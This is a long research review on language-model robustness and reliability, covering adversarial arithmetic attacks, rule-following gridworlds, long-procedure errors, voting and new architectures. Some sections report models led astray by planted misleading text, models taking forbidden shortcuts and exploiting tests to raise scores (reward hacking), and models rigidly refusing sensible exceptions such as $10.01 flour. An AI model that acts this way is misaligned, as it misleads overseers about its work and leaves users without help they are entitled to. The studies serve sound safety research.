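In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could still add small numbers, such as 2 + 2, when they inserted a misleading passage before the end of the question. Another language model wrote the passages, and the researchers kept the ones that led to wrong answers.

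Every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, answered some of these questions wrongly. Larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more resistant than smaller ones. Getting a model to give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting it to give any wrong answer. The models could add 2 and 2 correctly without misleading text, so the difficulty was in working out which parts of a text to believe, not in carries or rare digits. Working that out is also a large part of dealing with a dishonest customer.

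Freeman and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a version of PaLM 2 on successful attacks. The trained model resisted new attacks from the same source much better, and it also resisted most of a set of handwritten attacks that were not in its training data. For example, a single assertion of a false answer was enough to make the original model answer wrongly, but the trained model did so only after the assertion had been repeated thousands of times.

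One handwritten attack, which used a philosophical style of argument, still worked after training, and changing a few words at the end of the question could make others work again. Increasing the training set from 500 attacks to 30,000 didn't noticeably change accuracy on new ones. After about 1,000 training steps, the model also became much worse at simple copying exercises, and its scores on some unrelated language tasks fell. As an alternative to training, the researchers had a second model revise the answer according to a short list of principles. This brought an untrained model almost up to the level of the trained one, but it made the trained one worse, and the researchers couldn't say why.

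"Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic" calls adversarial arithmetic "a useful microcosm of the more general problem of alignment", because it is easy to check an answer but hard to list every possible attack. The comparison seems fair for attacks. Training Redwood's injury classifier similarly made attacks harder to find but didn't eliminate them. Unlike the general problem, though, arithmetic leaves no doubt about which answer is right.

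Later models have done better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, 2024 models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The models had to add or multiply while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained the models against these attacks. Sometimes a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needed it to carry out the attacker's instructions.

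There were exceptions here too. An attacker who could directly set enough of the model's internal vectors, which ordinary users can't do, still succeeded. Another attack worked by getting the model to reason less, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview.

Extra reasoning may also help some models more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and supports this with tests on several kinds of model and attack. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Short prefixes unrelated to the question still led these models to wrong answers on mathematical problems. The researchers had another model check whether the prefixes had changed the problems themselves. It found that three-token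 prefixes might have done so in rare cases, and five-token prefixes in none.

### Reasons to break a rule

Redwood came to see deliberate rule-breaking as the more important kind of failure. To study it on rule tasks, researchers have to give a capable model an incentive to break the rule.

Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, placed language models in a four-by-four grid and told them to reach a green square. In some trials, the instructions also included an overriding rule, such as never to step on a red square. In half of the layouts, the model couldn't reach the goal without breaking the rule.

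OpenAI's o4-mini followed all three of Potham's rules in every trial, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always broke the one about red squares. But a model could also obey a rule because it lacked the skill to break it. Llama 4 Scout obeyed a ban on picking up a blue key 95% of the time and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick only 30%, largely because Scout was bad at picking things up. Rules also made the models less useful. In one layout, adding the red-square rule cut the average success rate from 80% to 14%, even though there was a safe detour. Each combination of model and layout had only ten trials, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the test shows that a rule can conflict with a goal even in a tiny task.

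Researchers can also create the conflict through rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, for language models. Some games have a visible score, which the model receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. In one game, a shortcut leads through a forbidden area, and the visible score penalizes taking it only when a supervisor is present. All four large models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average visible score of 28 and a hidden score of 13.

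Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with up to 14 billion weights, to increase the visible score. It rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse, because training had settled on a strategy that raised the visible score before the models found the safe one.

The prompts didn't state the designer's goal, so these results don't show that the models knowingly broke a rule. To check whether this mattered, Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal in a game about completing laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but another model reached 48 without being told. Good scores could be misleading too. One model did well in a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, but only because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

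*ImpossibleBench* (2025) leaves less room for misunderstanding by altering programming tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. A model that passes has therefore exploited the tests, and a program can count how often this happens. In these tasks, the model has a written specification, a reason to violate it and the skill to do so.

A designed rule task can thus include temptation, but the temptation is artificial, and a model may treat a red square in a game differently from a real person's medical records. Results from the games alone can't show how far behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in the other.

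### When people disagree about the answer

The o1 experiments included tasks where the right answer was less clear than in arithmetic, and longer reasoning had mixed benefits on these tasks. In one test, an attacker rewrote requests for harmful information until the model gave a useful reply. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helped, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. They attribute this to ambiguity rather than a lack of robustness. Much information has both harmful and harmless uses, so once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, answering might not have violated the model's policy. Even human judges often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful.

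They compare a model to a judge who applies the law. Their arithmetic tests measure how reliably the model applies a clear rule, and they leave the question of how to write good rules to other research. Separating the two problems was sensible, but it means that their best results come from tasks that already had good rules.

Even a simple policy can have disputed cases. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people and a range of language models what they would do in everyday situations. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. A short program can check whether the price is above the limit. The models almost always refused to buy the flour, but 92% of the human participants said they would buy it. In another situation, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition,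 and a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. About 73% of people would process the return, while the models mostly refused.

The models failed here because they followed the stated rule too exactly, so more reliable rule-following would not have helped. It is also hard to write a better rule that a program could check. When an address was 0.01 miles outside a delivery area, 60% of people approved the delivery and 40% didn't, so neither answer is clearly correct.

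DiSorbo and colleagues brought models' decisions closer to human ones by fine-tuning the models on people's answers together with their explanations. As few as 50 examples changed the decisions of OpenAI models, including in situations unlike the ones in training. But the examples had to come from people, so the method loses the main advantage of a rule task.

Researchers can more easily simulate tasks whose answers are undisputed but take a lot of work to check. They can choose a task that has a checker and not let the training method use it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained networks on algorithmic tasks without any outside reward for correct answers. They built the training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems, as people might have to do for tasks too complicated to judge directly. They could still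 use the known answers to test whether the method worked.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used known answers in a similar way in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever a question contained the name "Bob", to represent a model whose output nobody can trust or easily verify. They then tried to read the correct answers from the models' internal vectors. Their best method recovered 89% of the performance lost to the errors, on a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to develop the method.

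The objection holds for tasks whose correct answers are disputed. Writing a checker requires first deciding what counts as correct, and that decision is often the hard part of giving advice or applying a refund policy. Making a rule task longer or surrounding it with hostile text doesn't add this difficulty. For example, a network might keep to the $10 limit through any number of attacks and still leave the friend without flour for the cake.

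## How reliably do large language models carry out exact procedures?

The best general-purpose language models of late 2026 do long arithmetic almost without error, even with no calculator or code. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models 220 problems, with 20 for each length of number. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers.

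The test had 40 sums of those two lengths, the longest it included, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 7.5% of them wrong. These sums have 26,000 columns in total, so if each wrong answer came from a single mistake, the model made about one mistake per 9,000 columns. Its wrong answers were complete, well within the limit of 32,768 tokens, and in the same form as the right ones, so a reader would have had no sign that they were wrong. Five models with publicly downloadable weights got between 149 and 199 problems right, and mostly failed because they ran out of tokens.

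Models from 2025 had much more trouble when they had to write down the answer straight away. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others to reply with just the answer to sums of up to 100 digits. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. In most of the errors by the three named models, the model either lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one of them had moved a few places, or got a carry wrong in a borderline column, where the digits added up to 9 or 10.

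The carry errors looked independent of one another, with about the same risk in every borderline column. The alignment errors came from the way GPT-5 reads digits, in groups of three. It was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

Addition also appears many times in models' training data. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 open-weight models on procedures they couldn't have memorized. Each procedure had between 5 and 95 steps, and each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier results. The prompt listed every step. Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95. Accuracy was also 24 percentage points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the previous step.

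Some of this decline probably comes from the size of the numbers. A procedure that multiplies by the same two-digit number 94 times can produce a result with more than 150 digits, and the grading required a match to three decimal places. But even when Panda and colleagues checked each step against the model's own earlier results, with a tolerance of 0.1%, the share of steps that a model completed before its first mistake fell from 89% to 28%. The averages include some weak models, two of which failed almost everything, and the study tested none of the leading closed models.

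### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then gets all n steps right with probability p^n. The table applies this formula to different error rates.

| Error rate per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 |
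| 0.1% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 0.00007% | 99.9% | about 1 million |

To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model can make only about seven errors per ten million.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

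H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, so short tests can understate progress on long tasks.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. To test what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models tested got the first turn right nearly every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the smaller open models, which has 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

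The error rate also rose as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Training to predict the next token may cause it, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

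Larger models handled long texts better but still showed self-conditioning, in which errors in earlier answers make further errors more likely. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the text also reduced it.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model can add numbers in any order and combine the partial sums, so it might not manage as many steps if each one depended on the last.

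### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), took failures on long tasks as evidence of a limit on reasoning itself. They gave reasoning models from early 2025 four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models wrote out all the moves, and a program checked them. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, usually with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

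The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near this point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

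A small, constant error rate could produce a similar collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight, and about once in 30,000 attempts with ten. Sinha and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to execution. They argue that the models must have had the right plan, because they made many correct moves before going wrong.

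Other critics objected to the test itself. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a long solution doesn't make a puzzle difficult, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to work out. It reports that several models, when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, almost always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. The solution itself has 32,767 moves, too many to write out within Apple's token limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the larger versions of River Crossing had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together.

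Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping the largest Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, but they kept their conclusion. They pointed out that the models' first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Random choice of tokens was not the main cause, since DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at eight disks when it always picked the most likely token. In River Crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

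The early mistakes show that the models hadn't run out of space, but not that their reasoning had broken down, because a model that gets 99% of moves right will typically make its first mistake within the first hundred. River Crossing is better evidence for Apple's view. Eleven moves are too few for small slips to explain the failures, so the models probably didn't have a correct plan. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

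### Voting on every step

Engineers can make an unreliable component more reliable by repeating its work. If a model is right 99% of the time and gives three independent answers, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

so a majority vote fails only about 0.03% of the time. With five answers, it fails about 0.001% of the time. The error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

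Scaling up the model has reduced errors much more slowly than voting. In measured scaling laws, error falls only as a power of the computing used, typically with an exponent below one. If the exponent were one half, reducing the error from 1% to 0.001% would take a million times as much computing, while voting needs five times as much.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning before it answers. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained only the standard strategy, the previous move and the current position, so the model never saw a long record of its own mistakes. It had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes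 ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

Suppose the right answer comes up with probability p, and it has only one wrong competitor. The probability that the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If 0.1% of answers are wrong and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, and a million-step task fails about once in a thousand attempts. If 1% of answers are wrong, a lead of three gives only about a one-in-three chance of completing the task, but a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In the actual run, all million moves were correct.

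The method depends on very small steps. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting, which they applied to the outcome of many steps instead of to each step.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If one question in a thousand led the model to the same wrong answer nearly every time, more votes would only make that answer more certain to win, and the error rate could never fall much below 0.1%. Meyerson and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Before the main run, they tested the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected.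 One move took 18 votes to settle. In its wrong answers for that move, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

Discarding long or badly formatted answers made shared errors less common. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the question between votes or using several models. Different models may still share errors if they were trained on similar texts.

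Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as moves in a puzzle. Two replies to someone who is thinking of leaving a job may recommend the same thing in different words, or use similar words but differ on the one point that matters. Meyerson and colleagues propose that another language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make errors. Where people disagree about what is right, the majority answer is only the one the model gives most often.

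Someone also had to supply the strategy and divide the puzzle into moves. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the models divide up multiplication problems themselves, voting on how to do it. With enough votes, the system got every product of two 5-digit numbers right and about 95% of products of two 6-digit numbers.

### Leaving the procedure to a program

A few lines of code can solve the same puzzle without any voting. Language models can write and run such code, and for most exact procedures this is the easiest way to get a reliable answer. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes in addition when it could run code. With code, the model doesn't have to work out each digit of a 1,000-digit sum itself. The remaining mistakes came from not using the code or from copying its result wrongly.

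Whether a model that runs code counts as following the rule depends on the purpose. Someone who only needs the answer can judge the model and its tools together. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to study reasoning, so they didn't allow tools. They compare their test to a mathematics exam that students take without software. Running code doesn't show that a network can carry out an exact rule itself, because the network has learned to recognize the rule and write it down, and the computer carries it out.

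In Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, a language model with about 0.9 billion weights works out every digit, while an ordinary program moves it around a worksheet. At each step, the model receives only three cells of the sheet and returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Across all its procedures, which include long division and square roots, there are only 2,446 possible inputs of this kind. Mohsenvand checked the model on every one and used the proof language Lean to prove that a model that passes this check makes no errors on problems of any length, provided the surrounding program works correctly. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

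The neural programmer-interpreters of 2017 allowed a similar proof, because each call began with a fresh memory. Mohsenvand also proves that no such check is possible when each step can depend on all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, there could be a model that passes them all and then fails on a longer problem.

Where no checker exists, tools can take over only the parts of a task that someone can state as a rule. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested models on airline baggage fees, tax regulations and the rules for basketball transactions. The models often confused similar rules, and miscalculated even when they had found the right one. Tools for mathematics and logic improved the results considerably, but a calculator can't determine which baggage rule applies to a passenger. A conversational version of Sketchpad has the same limitation,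 and turned only about 93% of word problems into the correct calculation.

Code can calculate how long someone's savings will last if they leave their job, but it can't determine how much an unhappy year at work should count in that decision.

### Reliability on everyday tasks

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by itself using tools, such as a web browser or a shop's database. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents and had each one attempt every task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files, and the airline tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, which make automatic grading unreliable, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

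The team's reliability score, which is separate from accuracy, averages three things: how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and how well it handles changes such as rephrased instructions or faulty tools. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

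One part of the score measures whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, it scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score on this measure. The most accurate agent on the tracker averages 0.85, so all five attempts had the same outcome on roughly 77 to 84% of tasks. On the rest, a user's result would depend on luck.

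Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. On the airline tasks, agents most often broke the rule about charging or refunding the correct amount. The study is limited because it covers two sets of tasks with one agent set-up for each, and because a language model judged whether agents had broken the rules.

Longer tasks are harder still. *scBench-Long* (2026) tests agents on analysing single-cell data. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 21 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 2 of them all three times. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where agents operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take less than 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those that take well over two hours. The newer GPT-6 Astra ranked first in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second,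 completing 32 of 77 tasks, and many of the other models made substantial progress on hard tasks without finishing them.

Compounding errors partly explain why large language models fail at many tasks, but they are probably not the main reason. GPT-5 could carry out about 2,000 simple additions in a row with 80% accuracy, yet its successors still fail at many tasks with far fewer steps. The next step in a sum is always clear, whereas agents in *OSWorld 2.0* did worst when they had to work out or keep track of something the instructions didn't state, such as a setting that had changed while they were working.

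## Have methods found on simple tasks worked on open-ended ones?

Redwood gave up before it had moved any technique from simple tasks to harder ones, but other researchers have done so. Modern language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some combine attention with new kinds of layer. Both ideas came partly from experiments on arithmetic, copying and other toy tasks. So far they have mostly made models more capable. Techniques that began on simple tasks and went on to prevent rare failures on open-ended ones are much harder to find.

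### From long addition to chain of thought

A transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do only a limited amount of computation, however hard the question is. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out their steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives a 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

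Researchers fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained to write out the intermediate steps in a scratchpad learned the task, while models trained only on the final answers failed even at the largest size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones.

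Scratchpads also helped models work out the value of a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and predict the output of small artificial computer programs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials, after fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Small programs, three examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
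| Small programs, after fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |

The 26.5% depends on lenient marking. The models kept giving the final result the wrong variable name, and under strict marking they would have scored about zero.

On Python programs that people had written, the scratchpad model at first did worse than a model that predicted only the output. The scratchpad model had to predict every line that would run and the value of each variable after it. With only 374 programming problems to train on, it solved 5% of the test problems, compared with 10% for the output-only model. Nye and colleagues then had a model write 17,000 more programs, ran them, and trained on the resulting traces. Even programs that didn't solve their original problem were useful, because running them still produced a correct trace of what they did. The added programs raised the scratchpad model's score to 17% but lowered the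 output-only model's score. Adding traces and single lines of code from other sources raised the scratchpad model's score to 27%.

Nye and colleagues found that having models write their steps in a scratchpad helped on several tasks, but the benefit came from writing the steps while answering. When they trained models to add with a scratchpad and then retrained them to answer directly, the earlier training made no significant difference. Learning to trace programs also didn't help the model with the closely related task of writing them, where its success rate fell from 62% to 54%.

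In January 2022, two months after the scratchpad paper, Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked solutions in ordinary English into the prompt, and the model, without fine-tuning, wrote out its own reasoning before answering. On one set of school-level word problems, a model with 540 billion weights went from 18% to 57% correct. The method also helped with some common-sense questions, which, unlike column addition, have no standard procedure.

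Developers later used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Nye and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, with a reward for each right answer that would shrink as the scratchpad got longer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model by rewarding right answers, mainly to mathematics and programming problems. It did not reward brevity, and the model's chains of thought grew much longer during training.

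It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the work on addition. The two Google papers share an author, Maarten Bosma, so some influence is likely. But in 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues had already trained networks to write explanations before answering algebra word problems. That research used ordinary language from the start and might have led to chain of thought by itself. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes scratchpads, which store results for later steps to reuse, from chains of thought, which only set them out in order. The scratchpad experiments were probably one of several sources for chain of thought. Their particular contribution was clear evidence that writing the steps causes the improvement, which is easier to get from sums than from word problems.

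### Recall tests and new kinds of layer

In network design, the influence of simple tasks is easier to trace, because the designers explained which test had led them to which change.

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A *state-space model* is a kind of recurrent network that avoids this cost. At each step i it combines the new input uᵢ with a fixed-size state xᵢ₋₁ and produces an output yᵢ:

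xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ,

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ.

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, and they then stay the same for every token. In 2022, such models were good at processing sound but clearly worse than transformers at predicting text.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two toy tasks. One of them, *associative recall*, gives the network a list of pairs and then repeats one of the letters:

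a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

The right answer is 2, because 2 followed the first a. Two earlier state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, often got such questions wrong. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could not remember what came just after a particular token or compare tokens in different places.

They built a layer called H3 to supply both. One part of it keeps the last few tokens in a short memory. When this memory shows that the previous token was "a", a multiplication lets the current token, "2", into a second memory that lasts for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, another multiplication lets the "2" out.

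They then trained larger versions of each design on ordinary web text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 99.8% | 21.0 |
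| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap, and a version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, describes H3 as the first to come this close. The toy scores don't match the language scores perfectly, though, since S4D was better than Gated State Spaces at associative recall but worse at predicting text.

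In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao started from a different toy task, *selective copying*. In an example from *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024), the input "a, blank, blank, b, blank, c, blank, copy" should produce the output "a b c". If the letters always came at the same places, a network could solve the task by shifting everything by a fixed distance. When the gaps are random, it has to tell letters from blanks and remember only the letters. A state-space model that treats every token the same way has great difficulty with this.

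Gu and Dao made the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, it becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ,

where hₜ is now the state, xₜ the input, and gₜ a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from xₜ. For a blank, gₜ can be close to 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged. For a letter it can be larger, so that the letter enters the state. A full layer has many such states and can hold several letters.

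This change alone raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%, and the complete Mamba design reached 99.8%. On a recall task similar to Fu and colleagues', Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and worked perfectly on sequences of a million. In language tests of models with up to 1.3 billion weights, it was the first attention-free design to match a strong modern transformer.

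### Do small tests predict the quality of large models?

Two successful designs don't establish a general link between results on simple and open-ended tasks, so Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) set out to measure one in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They tested 21 designs, each two blocks deep, on six toy tasks that take minutes to train on: selective copying, three kinds of recall, compressing a sequence into a single vector, and memorizing a fixed list of pairs. They also trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights.

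Among successive versions of the Hyena design, those with higher average toy scores had lower perplexity at every training budget. The link was noisier across different families of design, and scores on the memorization task varied too little to predict anything. The toy tests therefore seem more useful for checking whether a change improves a particular design than for choosing between unrelated ones. Poli and colleagues also used the toy scores to decide which designs to scale up. This saves money, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected designs would have done well on language. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) argues that one popular version of associative recall is too easy and artificial for researchers to learn much about large models from it.

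*Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduced the *Canon layer* and tested it on both toy tasks and larger language models. The layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors for that token and the three before it. On toy tasks, in networks with fewer than 100 million weights, it doubled the number of reasoning steps a network could handle. But in ordinary language models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, any gain was generally smaller than the random variation between runs.

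In a follow-up with the same main title, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights on at least ten times as much text. This time, transformers with Canon layers did better in all eight matched comparisons. At the largest size, they scored 62.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary transformer, and they reached the ordinary transformer's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The new models also had a different position encoding, so the Canon layers may not account for all of the improvement. The toy-task results had also led to a more surprising prediction, that a very simple recurrent design with Canon layers would catch up with a more elaborate one. In the follow-up, the simple design came within 0.3 points of the elaborate one on an average of 13 benchmarks.

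On toy tasks, transformers learned multi-step lookups faster than recurrent designs did, but this advantage hasn't been confirmed in large models. Allen-Zhu gave the models facts about three pairs of people, for example that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, and then asked when Bob was born. Without a chain of thought, nearly every model did about as well as guessing, and the best got only about half the questions right, so the test couldn't show which design was better.

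Allen-Zhu concludes that toy tasks are better for comparing designs, because each of the largest training runs costs about $100,000 and still can't reveal the differences between them. The Canon results give this some support, since an effect that was invisible in the smaller language models appeared in the larger ones. But the same reasoning could protect any toy result from refutation, if agreement with a large model counts as confirmation and disagreement is taken to mean only that the model was too small.

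In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights and recurrent layers in place of three-quarters of its attention layers. It needed 49% fewer training tokens than a closely comparable transformer to reach the same MMLU score. Small versions of this design were also nearly perfect on toy programs that shuffle a set of pointers and then use one of them to look up a bit. They remained so as the programs grew longer, while transformers and purely recurrent networks got worse.

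At each update, the recurrent layer multiplies part of its memory by some factor, and the toy result depended on whether that factor could be negative. Negative factors let the layer reverse a stored value's sign instead of only making it fade, which helps the layer swap things back and forth. Without them, the hybrid got only 57% of the longest toy programs right, when guessing a 0 or 1 would get about 50%. In language models with about a billion weights, however, the two versions performed practically equally. Their prediction errors were 0.669 bits per byte with negative factors and 0.667 without.

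Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, which holds that the hybrid learns faster because it can express more kinds of computation. Results on the toy programs also poorly predicted results on real code. After the main stage of training, the 7-billion-weight hybrid scored 17.1 on programming tests and the transformer scored 19.6. The hybrid moved slightly ahead only after a further stage of training.

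### Methods that stayed where they were

Some of the best results on long addition came from position encodings designed for numbers. In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues introduced Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's position within its own number so that a transformer can match hundreds with hundreds. With these embeddings, transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got as many as 99% of 100-digit additions right. Position coupling works similarly.

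Abacus embeddings also helped with multiplication and sorting, but neither method seems to have become a standard part of general-purpose language models. This is partly a guess, because developers of closed models don't publish their designs, but GPT-5's trouble lining up digits supports it. The special encodings may be unnecessary now that the best models can add long numbers by writing out their work.

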